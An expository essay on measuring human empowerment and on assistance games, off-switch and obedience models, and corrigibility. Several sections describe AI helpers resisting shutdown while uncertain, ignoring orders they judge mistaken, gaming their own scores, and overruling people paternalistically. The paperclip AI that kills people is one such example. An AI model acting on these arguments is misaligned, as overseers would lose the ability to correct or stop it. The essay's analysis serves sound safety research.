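Suppose a person sits in a room with two buttons. One turns a lamp on the roof red and the other turns it blue. A neighbour can see the lamp but not the buttons. If the person is equally likely to press either button, the neighbour starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which. A bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four equally likely possibilities give 2 bits, eight give 3, and *n* give log₂ *n*. The average uncertainty is lower when the probabilities are unequal. Information theorists call this average the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility.

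When the neighbour sees the lamp, he knows which button she pressed, and his uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information between the button and the lamp is the size of this fall:

*I*(button; lamp) = *H*(button) − *H*(button | lamp)

The last term is the uncertainty about the button that remains, on average, after he has seen the lamp.

If a helper who likes red rewires the lamp to stay red whichever button she presses, the mutual information is 0. If the wiring is merely faulty and gives the wrong colour one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. These few errors reduce it by nearly half a bit because the neighbour never knows which presses went wrong. If the wiring is perfect but she prefers red and presses that button nine times in ten, the mutual information is only about 0.47 bits, because the neighbour could usually guess the colour without looking. This last loss comes entirely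 from her habits, so anyone designing a measure of steering capacity has to decide whether habits should count.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, decided that they should not. They defined an agent's empowerment as the most information that its actions could carry into what it later perceives:

empowerment = max *I*(*Aⁿ*; *S*), over all possible ways of choosing the actions

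Here *Aⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions starting now, and *S* is what the agent's senses register *n* steps later. The maximum is the channel capacity, which Claude Shannon introduced for communication lines. A person who nearly always presses red still has an empowerment of 1 bit, because she could press the buttons equally often.

The three wanted one quantity to replace the many particular things that organisms seek, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which bring more options. Counting the available actions would not be enough, since several actions may have the same result. They counted only effects that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this adds nothing to her empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*,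 stress that the measure concerns potential. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

A helper affects a person's empowerment by changing the probabilities that link her actions to results. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write these probabilities as

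*p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*b* | *s*) *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over the helper's actions *b*

The person takes action *a* in state *s*, the helper takes action *b* with a probability given by its policy *π*, and the world then moves to state *s′* with probability *P*. Averaging over the helper's possible actions gives the probability of each next state for each action the person could take, with the helper's influence included. The same set of actions can therefore give the person a different steering capacity under each helper policy.

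The policies from the earlier table illustrate this measure. Suppose a person can earn $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000, and only the final sum counts as a result. Without help, she has 2 bits of empowerment. A helper that tops her earnings up to $1 million reduces this to 0. A helper that makes a flat gift, doubles her earnings or closes half the gap to $1 million leaves it at 2, because four different earnings still produce four different sums. The size of the differences matters only when chance also affects the sum. If chance adds or removes up to $100,000, the sums overlap when the helper closes half the gap, because they are only $125,000 apart. Without help, they are $250,000 apart and remain distinct.

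Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, let habits back in. Their effective empowerment is

E Σ *γᵗ* *I*(*aₜ*; *s⁺* | *sₜ*), summed over times *t*

where E stands for the average over how events might unfold, *aₜ* is the person's action at time *t*, *sₜ* is the state she is in, *s⁺* is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later times. They compute it from the way the person and the helper actually behave. This is partly for convenience, since recordings show what people do and not what they would do if they used every option to the full. The team, which uses the measure to train helpers, also proves that it guarantees a minimum for how well people do by their own goals on average. The proof assumes that possible goals cover all states of the world evenly, that every state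 is reachable, and that the measure looks far enough ahead. Real goals are unlikely to meet the first condition, because almost nobody cares about most of the ways a room's dust could lie.

Measuring only actual behaviour can also make a capable person look powerless. Someone who always wants the lamp red and always presses red has an effective empowerment of 0, although the lamp would have turned blue if she had pressed the other button. To distinguish her from a person whose buttons don't work, a measure has to include what she would do if she wanted something else.

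### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals. A goal in their model is a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which she owns a bakery. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced slightly for every step of delay. Then they combine these probabilities:

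individual power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*, summed over all possible goals

The exponent *ζ* (zeta) is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. Individual power is roughly the number of goals within a person's reach, on a logarithmic scale, so someone who could attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits.

The formula follows from seven requirements on how a score should behave. The score must depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. It must rise smoothly whenever a goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect how they rank, and adding an unreachable goal must not change the score. Together, these four requirements imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. Fifth, to favor reliability, the score must rise when some probability moves from a less attainable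 goal to a more attainable one. Sixth, delaying everything equally must not change how situations rank, which makes each term a power of *C*(*g*) with an exponent above 1. Finally, when life divides into two parts that don't affect each other, their scores must add up, which produces the logarithm.

The preference for reliability is the most open to dispute. With an exponent of 1, a person who is certain to attain either of two goals scores 1 bit, and so does a person with an even chance at each of four. With an exponent of 2, the first person still scores 1 bit but the second scores 0. That seems right for someone who needs to make plans. But the formula also ranks a person who is sure of one goal above a person with an even chance at each of two, and someone who values variety could reasonably prefer to be the second person.

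Because *C*(*g*) comes from a model of how people behave, individual power can account for their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With an exponent of 2, a menu of 4 gives her 1.6 bits of power, a menu of 19 gives her 2.4, and a menu of 100 gives her only 1.5, because by then she picks wrongly five times out of six. Her empowerment would keep rising as the menu grew, reaching 6.6 bits for 100 options, because it is calculated as if she made the best possible use of them.

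Individual power is the measure closest to what the first section called reach. It can give a dependent person a high score when goals can be met together. If the three goals on the list are to be housed, healthy and solvent, and a helper guarantees all three whatever the person does, she scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, without deciding anything. This cannot happen when the goals exclude one another, because a helper that guarantees one of them rules out the rest.

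### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors connect these measures through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer of events could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Formally, it is the mutual information between her goal and the whole course of events. If she has one of *N* goals, all equally likely as far as the observer knows, revelation can't exceed log₂ *N* bits. The paper's main theorem puts four quantities in order:

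floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor requires goals that exclude one another. Given that, an observer can guess what the person wanted by looking at which goal the events satisfied. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and an observer who is usually right has little uncertainty left. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of such guesses into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. The result is

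floor = log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1), with *e* = 1 − 2^(individual power) / *N*

where *e* is the highest error rate compatible with the person's individual power, and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. When *e* is as high as the error rate of random guessing, the floor is 0. When she can attain every goal for certain, *e* is 0, and the floor equals the maximum of log₂ *N*.

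Revelation cannot exceed realised influence, which is the information that the person's actual actions pass on to later events. The helper in this model does not know her goal, so the goal can affect events only through her actions, and events cannot reveal more about it than those actions passed on. Because she also reacts to events as they happen, the proof uses James Massey's "directed information", which counts what flows from actions to later events and leaves out the effect of events on her next action. Realised influence cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum influence across all the ways she could behave, including the way she actually does.

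Raising a person's individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for everything above it in the chain. But the middle step fails if the helper learns her goal by reading her mind. It could deliver whatever she wanted while she sat still, so events would reveal her goal completely even though her actions carried no information. The theorem covers the helper with perfect foresight that Yudkowsky imagined only when that helper ignores what it knows about her goals.

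#### Seven switches and four rooms

A high score at the upper end of the chain guarantees nothing about the scores lower down. The paper shows this with two small examples. In one, a person in a hall wants to enter one of the four rooms leading off it. There is also a board with seven switches that have no bearing on any of the four goals. She has three steps, and in each she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The helper decides whether the doors or the switches work.

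Suppose the helper turns on the switches and locks the doors. At each step, the person can flip one of seven switches or change nothing, so there are eight possible outcomes. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 sequences of outcomes, so her empowerment is 9 bits. But she cannot enter any room. Whichever room she wants, she spends all three steps at a locked door, so an observer who sees only what changes learns nothing about her goal.

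If the helper turns on the doors instead, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three moments, or enter none. That makes 13 possible courses of events, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. She can reach any goal with certainty, and revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. A helper that maximized her empowerment would still choose the board, which gives her 5.30 bits more. The board gives more empowerment whenever there are more switches than goals, and adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

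#### The scrambled interface

Revelation can also be high when a person never gets what she wants. The other example has two goals and an interface that delivers whichever one she pursues 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, she gets the same failure whichever goal she pursued. An observer learns her goal nine times out of ten and learns nothing the tenth time, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Then someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other one 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal nine times out of ten, so revelation remains 0.9 bits, but her chance of getting what she wants has fallen from 90% to zero.

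| Interface | Chance of attaining the pursued goal | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| Doors work, switches dead | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Two goals, correct connections | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Two goals, swapped connections | 0% | 0 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |

The empowerment figures in the last two rows assume that she has only two actions and a single step. They are equal because mutual information depends on how reliably results can be told apart, and swapping the labels doesn't change that. No measure with this property can detect the swap. A person who discovered the swap would aim for the opposite of what she wanted, so the example applies to someone who has not worked out what her controls do or has no chance to adapt.

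#### 50,000 random states

These examples are built to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated simulated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose from eight actions, each with five possible outcomes that had random probabilities. Each outcome was one of her possible goals, and she always took the action most likely to produce the one she wanted.

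The predicted order held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274, out of a possible 2.32. Most of the missing revelation was due to chance, because a given outcome could have followed from several actions. A small part was due to different goals leading to the same action, which happened in about a third of the states. This overlap can matter much more elsewhere. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal.

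Empowerment and revelation picked the same state as the best of the 50 in 57.8% of environments. Revelation and the floor, which ranks states in the same order as individual power, did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement. When revelation and the floor disagreed, choosing by the floor usually gave up little revelation, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But the simulation had no useless switches and no swapped connections, so it shows how well the measures agree in favourable conditions. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and real life has far more of both.

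The work is new. The team discloses that Claude, an AI model, did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and that other AI instances checked the results. The proofs rely on established inequalities, and readers can check the two small examples by hand.

### Estimates from interaction logs

Nobody can read individual power off a record of what happened, because it includes the chance of attaining goals that the person never pursued. For systems already in use, the same paper offers a different lower bound on revelation, which also works when goals overlap. It compares two rates. One is *p*, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is *q*, how often a session would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list, which equals the average number of goals that a session satisfies divided by the number on the list. Revelation is at least

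*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose an assistant's users have ten possible goals. Users achieve the goal they are pursuing in 80% of sessions, and an average session satisfies two of the ten. Then *q* is 20%, and the bound is 1.2 bits out of a possible 3.3. After an update, the assistant does much more unasked, so an average session satisfies five goals, but the success rate stays at 80%. The bound drops to about 0.28 bits. If the assistant satisfied all ten goals in every session, every user would succeed, but the bound would be 0 because the result would not depend on what the user wanted.

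The lower bound can fall even when revelation stays the same, because the formula ignores when and how people attained their goals. It can also be positive for a terrible assistant. An assistant that always avoids the user's goal and satisfies five of the other nine gets 1 bit, so an analyst also has to check that *p* is above *q*.

The data requirements are also heavy. An analyst needs a list of candidate goals, logs divided into stretches in which each user had a single goal, and a record of which goals each stretch satisfied. Software can produce that record when a goal corresponds to a definite pattern in the log, such as a confirmed booking. The analyst must also know which goal each user was pursuing, and a log of requests contains only what people asked for. The formula assumes that all the listed goals are equally common, so the analyst would have to choose or weight the sessions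 to make them so. Ruiz-Serra's team intends the estimate for monitoring only, because a system rewarded for its own score would learn to distort it.

### Where the numbers can mislead

The switches in the hall are worthless only because no goal on the list concerns them. If the person wanted to set a pattern on the board, the helper that locked the doors would be serving her well. Every measure that refers to goals depends in this way on who drew up the list and how finely they divided it. Splitting "owns a bakery" into "owns a bakery with a red door" and "owns a bakery with a blue door" adds an attainable goal for a person who could own either, though her prospects are the same. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal, and they suggest drawing goals from what language models have learned about people in general. A list can include the goal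 of stopping the helper, so that the measure covers some of what the first section called control. None of these measures tests whether the goals are the person's own.

Errors in the model of the person also affect the measure of individual power. If the model overestimates her skill, the score will overestimate her power. A helper judged by this score would therefore do better if the model overstated people's competence. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system could form convenient but inaccurate models and fall into "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. The theorem has the same weakness, because its floor applies to the modelled person and extends to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

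People's understanding of their controls is particularly hard to model. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, illustrates this with an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Her measured empowerment would be enormous, but she couldn't use it to get anything she wanted. A commenter compares a piano with software for editing sound waves directly, noting that a musician can get much further with the piano even though the software can produce any sound. Individual power can reflect this difference if the model of the person includes her ignorance, since someone pressing buttons at random attains few goals. The post also suggests more direct tests, such as whether people can predict what a system will do, or whether they approve planted decisions that they ought to reject.

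Every measure also needs a baseline. Suppose a woman could attain four goals alone, eight with her present helper and sixteen with a different one. She has 3 bits, which is one more than she would have without help and one fewer than she could have had with the other helper. If she has let her own skills lapse and could now attain only two goals alone, losing the helper would leave her with 1 bit. Whether the helper has enlarged or reduced her agency depends on which of these figures one compares. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of requiring that people's long-term power never fall below its starting level. That would protect her from loss, but it would allow a helper to keep nearly all the benefits of progress for itself.

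### More power and a smaller share

Some researchers measure the person's share of the influence over a result instead of the amount. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate the fraction of the uncertainty about the result that remains once the machine's information and advice are known. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) applies a similar ratio to writing, calculating the fraction of a text's information that is shared with the person's input.

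Suppose an inspector sorts parts with the help of a machine that passes half of them. She makes the final decision but overrules the machine only once in a hundred times, at random. Her share on Douer and Meyer's measure is about 8%. If she sorted 70% of parts correctly alone and now sorts 95% correctly, the machine has made her much better at getting the result she wants, even though she now determines very little of it. Douer and Meyer themselves analyze weapons that select targets but let an operator decide whether to fire. They find that the human share is often low even when the operator has major functions, and conclude that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" does not ensure meaningful control.

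A larger share is not always better, since an inspector who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested their model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from more or less capable systems. The predicted shares correlated strongly with both the measured shares and the participants' own sense of how much they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, so they kept a larger share than was good for their results.

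The same split between amount and share can occur across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future of "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy through investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Growth could hide the change, because people's purchasing power would hold up. Heitzig and Potham describe how a helper could unintentionally cause something similar. An AI that does research to empower people, and tells them everything it finds, may make some discoveries that only it understands well enough to use, and so gain even more power than its users gain.

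How much the lost share matters depends on what people want. Someone whose wealth doubles while the economy grows tenfold can buy twice as much bread, but she may lose the only plot of land by the lake to a richer bidder, and her money will have less influence on what the economy produces. Individual power would reflect the loss of the land if owning it is among her possible goals, because her chance of attaining a goal depends on what everyone else does. It would reflect her lost influence over the economy only if her possible goals include some about the direction of society. If they covered only private consumption, the measure would show only gains.

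## What is left to decide when the helper pursues the person's own goals?

A helper can be built to pursue the person's own goals and none of its own, but this doesn't guarantee that she stays in charge. In the standard formal model, the helper pays attention to her decisions mainly to learn what she wants, so it has less reason to do so as it learns.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined this model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. A helper that simply adopted the goals it found would go wrong, because after watching someone every morning it would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the helper has one fixed aim, which is that the person does well by her own preferences, and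 it has to find out what they are. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance sets the starting state of the world and the person's preferences, *θ* (theta). She knows *θ*, while the helper knows only how likely each possible *θ* is.
2. The person and the helper each observe the state and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state, her action, the helper's action and her preferences. Each sees what the other did.
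4. The world moves to a new state, and the second and third steps repeat.

Because the person and the helper share a reward, both gain when she teaches it what she wants. The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She can make two items, and then the helper can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the helper might take two staples as a sign that she mostly wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the helper makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to gain about 4 from the helper's.

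Her own two items add almost nothing to the total, but her choice has a large effect because the helper learns from it. If the helper had already learned from last year's orders that *θ* was 0.49, it would make 50 of each whatever she did, and her choice would affect only her own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the helper responds only to the current state of the world and its belief about *θ*. Her past choices therefore affect such a helper only by changing the state of the world or the helper's belief about *θ*.

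What the helper learns from the person's action also depends on what she would have done if her preferences were different. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point about assistance games in general. Making one of each shows that she is nearly indifferent only if someone who strongly preferred staples would have made two staples.

For years, researchers studied assistance games mostly on small grids, with about ten possible preferences or fewer and simple goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with far more varied goals and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences. A larger game gives the helper more to find out, so the person's choices may stay informative for longer, but they still matter because the helper learns her preferences from them.

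### When is it worth asking?

A helper defers when it lets the person's decision stand even though it could have acted on its own judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a helper would choose to do this. The helper is considering an action but does not know how valuable it would be to the person. It can act at once, which leaves her no chance to stop it, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the helper off, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

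If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse for the helper than acting immediately. The helper can infer from her decision whether the action is good for her. It strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. This only works if her decision depends on the action's value. A switch that lightning flips at random would give the helper no information about the action, so the helper would have no reason to leave that switch working.

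People's decisions are informative but imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

A simple example, which does not come from the paper, shows when the helper should ask the person before acting. Suppose an action is worth +10 to her with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. If the helper acts at once, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 10(2*p* − 1). If it asks her, she gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. The expected value of asking is therefore 10*p*(1 − *q*) − 10(1 − *p*)*q*, or 10(*p* − *q*). Asking is better only when 1 − *p* is greater than *q*, so the helper should ask only if it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

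| Chance that the helper is right (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of asking, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

A more capable helper will usually be wrong less often, while the person's error rate may stay the same. The helper therefore defers to her less as the gap in capability grows, even though it is still trying to get her what she wants.

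The reason to ask fades more slowly when the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. If the possible gain is still 10, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.05, asking is worthwhile when the possible harm is more than about 52. If *p* is 0.9999, the harm has to be more than about 5,000. So a helper might keep asking about surgery long after it has stopped asking about dinner.

A helper can also have reason to defer because the person knows a crucial fact about the world that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the helper knows her preferences exactly. For example, if she has seen smoke in the hall, the helper can learn from her order to stop that something is wrong. Facts that only the helper knows weaken its reason to defer, because it may dismiss her order as the mistake of someone who hasn't seen them. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions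 under which an assistance-game helper is sure to respect a request to shut down, including that the person never makes the request needlessly and that the helper knows what she has observed.

### Orders that change nothing

The off-switch game involves a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a helper that receives a long series of orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The helper estimates her preferences from her orders and does what is best by that estimate, which may not be what she ordered.

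"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person is not perfectly rational, the best helper that pursues her goals does better for her than one that always obeys. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from this helper, although it also takes longer to learn from her. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best available.

But a helper that follows only the best orders would have done the same thing without them. By that stage, she could order anything or nothing and get the same result. The outcome no longer depends on her choices, though it still depends on her preferences, since the helper would have learned different ones from a different person. In the terms of the first section, she has ownership of the goals without dependence.

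Someone who cares only about results loses nothing by this, so Milli and colleagues think that in the long term, machines should decide intelligently when to obey. For now, they want machines to err on the side of obedience, because a machine's model of a person will almost certainly be wrong in some way.

In their simulations, a helper whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that always obeys. If the model instead includes things she doesn't care about, the helper obeys more than it would with a correct model, but still eventually learns what she wants. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest including too many possible preferences in the model rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the helper obeys every order and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the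 helper keeps obeying.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can make deference fail. In its example, a helper chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the helper value the −50 outcome at +54. A helper with this error always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Overall, the person gets the −50 outcome one time in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she could gain.

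An off switch that the helper may ignore doesn't solve this. The helper can learn from the person's order to stop which of the two cases it is in, but it would continue in both. If the programmers instead hard-code the helper to stop when told, the person can get an average of 0.9. Even then, the helper may find a way to avoid the situation in which she could give the order. Carey also tried rewarding the helper for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward equal to what it would lose by stopping worked if avoiding the switch left it slightly worse off, and failed if avoiding the switch left it slightly better off.

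The earlier theorems are still valid, because they assume that the helper reasons correctly from a correct model. A defender of assistance games could add that a programming error can ruin any safety measure. Carey answers that one small shutdown module is easier to verify than a helper's entire model of human values, and that a shutdown switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind, including environments where agents can rewrite their own reward. It instead proposes ranking several separate objectives, so that the helper decides whether to obey a shutdown order before it considers its task, and its deference no longer has to follow from its wish to help.

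### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, argues that even a helper with no bugs may have a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

Suppose a helper is pursuing one theory of what people want when its programmers try to switch it off. It concludes that the theory was wrong and that one of two others must be right, with equal probability. A compromise between the two would achieve, say, 50 out of 100 under either. Shutting down looks better, because the programmers would then pursue what they really want, less skilfully but in the right direction, and achieve 70. But the helper could also avoid the switch, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then achieve 100. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason left to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already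 has a reason to resist being shut down.

If the helper ended up with the right goal, this wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about results. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger of a wrong goal with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is uncertain what that colour is. When people try to stop it, it asks them for the colour, kills them, and makes red paperclips.

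The blog post also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who leads the research centre most closely associated with assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a procedure for learning values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a procedure could be much simpler than a full description of human values, but replied that if the AI learns the wrong values, learning them from people does nothing to make it accept correction. Russell also maintained that the AI would in the end let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the off-switch paper.

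Both positions depend on which theories of the person's goals the helper starts with. If one of them is correct and the helper learns properly from evidence, it will find that theory, and its refusal to stop will serve her. If none is correct, the helper may become certain of a false one, and more evidence will not correct it because it can interpret evidence only in terms of the theories it has. This is the same missing-feature problem, except that the helper is now too capable for anyone to overrule.

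#### Uncertainty that never resolves

Arbital argues that designers can't keep a helper deferential by making it permanently uncertain about the right goal. To defer, the helper must believe that people's behaviour reflects that goal, and then it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour gave it no information about the goal, it would have no reason to defer, and would average over the remaining possibilities and act on the average as if it were a fixed goal.

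Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a helper less sure than its evidence warrants makes it more willing to wait but reduces the value it creates. The loss is greater when the helper has more actions to choose from.

The person's wants might also keep changing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how both sides can learn good policies when every round brings a new state that only the person observes. This set-up also suggests an answer to Arbital's dilemma. If she wants something different each day, the helper would always have more to learn from her behaviour, so her choices would keep mattering. But the helper needs only to know what she wants, and if it could learn that from her face or her calendar, she wouldn't need to choose anything.

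A humbler helper might believe that its way of learning could be flawed. Arbital describes this approach as promising but unsolved. The helper would have to believe that it will reach the wrong answer even after accounting for the possibility of error, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to formalise that belief.

### If she wants to decide for herself

So far the person has cared only about results. Suppose instead that Amina, whose assistant plans her finances, wants to choose her own flat. The assistant knows her taste well enough to buy the flat she would have picked. Would it leave the choice to her?

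An assistant whose reward depends only on outcomes has no reason to let Amina choose her own flat. Its reward is the same however she comes to own the flat, so it will treat the weekends she spends viewing flats as wasted and buy the flat for her on Monday. Learning more about her cannot change this, because the reward would still be the same whether she chose the flat or the assistant did.

The general assistance game allows more than this, because its reward can depend on who did what. For example, the reward could be higher when Amina makes the purchase herself. But researchers often simplify the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one that depends only on the state of the world when they compute good ways for a person to teach a helper. The reward that Milli and colleagues use also depends on the helper's action, but not on the person's. Neither reward can represent a person's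 wish to do something themselves.

Even a reward that takes account of everyone's actions may not be enough. As with the $250 gift, two helpers can act identically and differ only in what they would have done if the person had chosen otherwise. To capture this, the reward needs an extra term:

total value = value of the outcome + *c* × (how far the outcome depends on her choice)

The weight *c* is how much Amina cares about choosing. The quantity in brackets has to be calculated from the helper's policy, and the measures in the previous section are candidates for it. A contract can partly replace this term. If the assistant can't buy anything without her signature, that requirement is a fact about the world, so even a reward based on states can depend on it.

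The extra term must reward the assistant when the outcome actually depends on Amina's choice. If the assistant earned the bonus whenever she clicked on a flat, it could show her three listings and buy the same flat whichever one she clicked. If it earned the bonus whenever she felt in control, it would have an incentive to convince her that her click had decided the purchase when it hadn't.

With this preference added to the earlier example, asking is worth 10(1 − *p* − *q*) + *c*, provided that her answer decides the matter. When *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.05, the helper asks if *c* is more than 0.4. As *p* approaches 1, this threshold rises towards 10*q*, or 0.5. A person who values the choice at more than 0.5 therefore keeps it however capable the helper becomes, even though she becomes less useful as a source of information.

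The loss from letting her decide grows with the stakes, however. If the action is worth 10,000 instead of 10, the loss can reach 500. With a fixed *c*, the helper would let her choose the wallpaper but would make the medical decisions itself. Many people would want the reverse. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents were less willing to delegate health than travel, which suggests that for some people *c* is larger when more is at stake.

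### Learning how much she wants it

The helper could estimate *c* from what she gives up to choose. If she insists on deciding when both know that *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.05, the choice must be worth at least 0.4 to her. But she may also insist because she thinks she is wrong less than 1% of the time, or because she doesn't trust the helper's figures. The helper could show her how often each of them has been right. If she accepts the record and still wants to decide, she probably values deciding.

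A helper whose model omits *c* will misread a person who repeatedly rejects good advice and accepts worse results. It can only conclude that she makes a lot of mistakes, so the more she insists on choosing, the higher it estimates *q* and the less often it asks her. This is a special case of what Milli's team found about missing features, and their remedy applies. The designers should include *c* even if they doubt that it matters, because a helper can learn that someone doesn't care about choosing, but can't learn about a preference that its model excludes.

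Amina can also tell the assistant which decisions she wants to make herself. She might ask it to handle her insurance without consulting her, to suggest investments, and to leave the flat to her. People sometimes misjudge how much control they want, and someone who asks for full control of her investments may find after a month that she hates it. The assistant can treat her instructions as strong evidence of what she wants and check with her from time to time. This assumes that the assistant does not change her wishes, since it could make its work easier by persuading her to care less about choosing.

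Some researchers would protect her choices differently, by having the helper expand what she is able to do instead of inferring what she wants. A helper that relies on an estimate of *c* leaves choices to her only because it believes she wants to make them, and it may start making them itself if its estimate changes.

### Should a helper ever overrule her?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, against her will, for her own good. A helper that stops asking at *p* = 0.99 is paternalistic in a fairly mild way, since it overrules her judgement in order to advance her own goals.

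The case for letting the helper decide is that mistakes can be terrible. Over a hundred decisions like the one in the table, a person who always decides for herself can expect 940 points, against 980 if the helper decides. She might happily accept that loss when the decisions are about furniture, but if they are about doses of a dangerous drug, her first mistake might kill her. Nobody thinks it wrongs the toddler to keep the car's off switch out of reach, and an adult might one day be as far behind her helper as the toddler is behind a competent driver. A helper would also find it hard to avoid judging what is good for her. As Astral Codex Ten notes, people want different things at different times, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and have a best self that disagrees with their actual self. A helper that infers preferences from behaviour must decide which of these wants and selves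 to serve.

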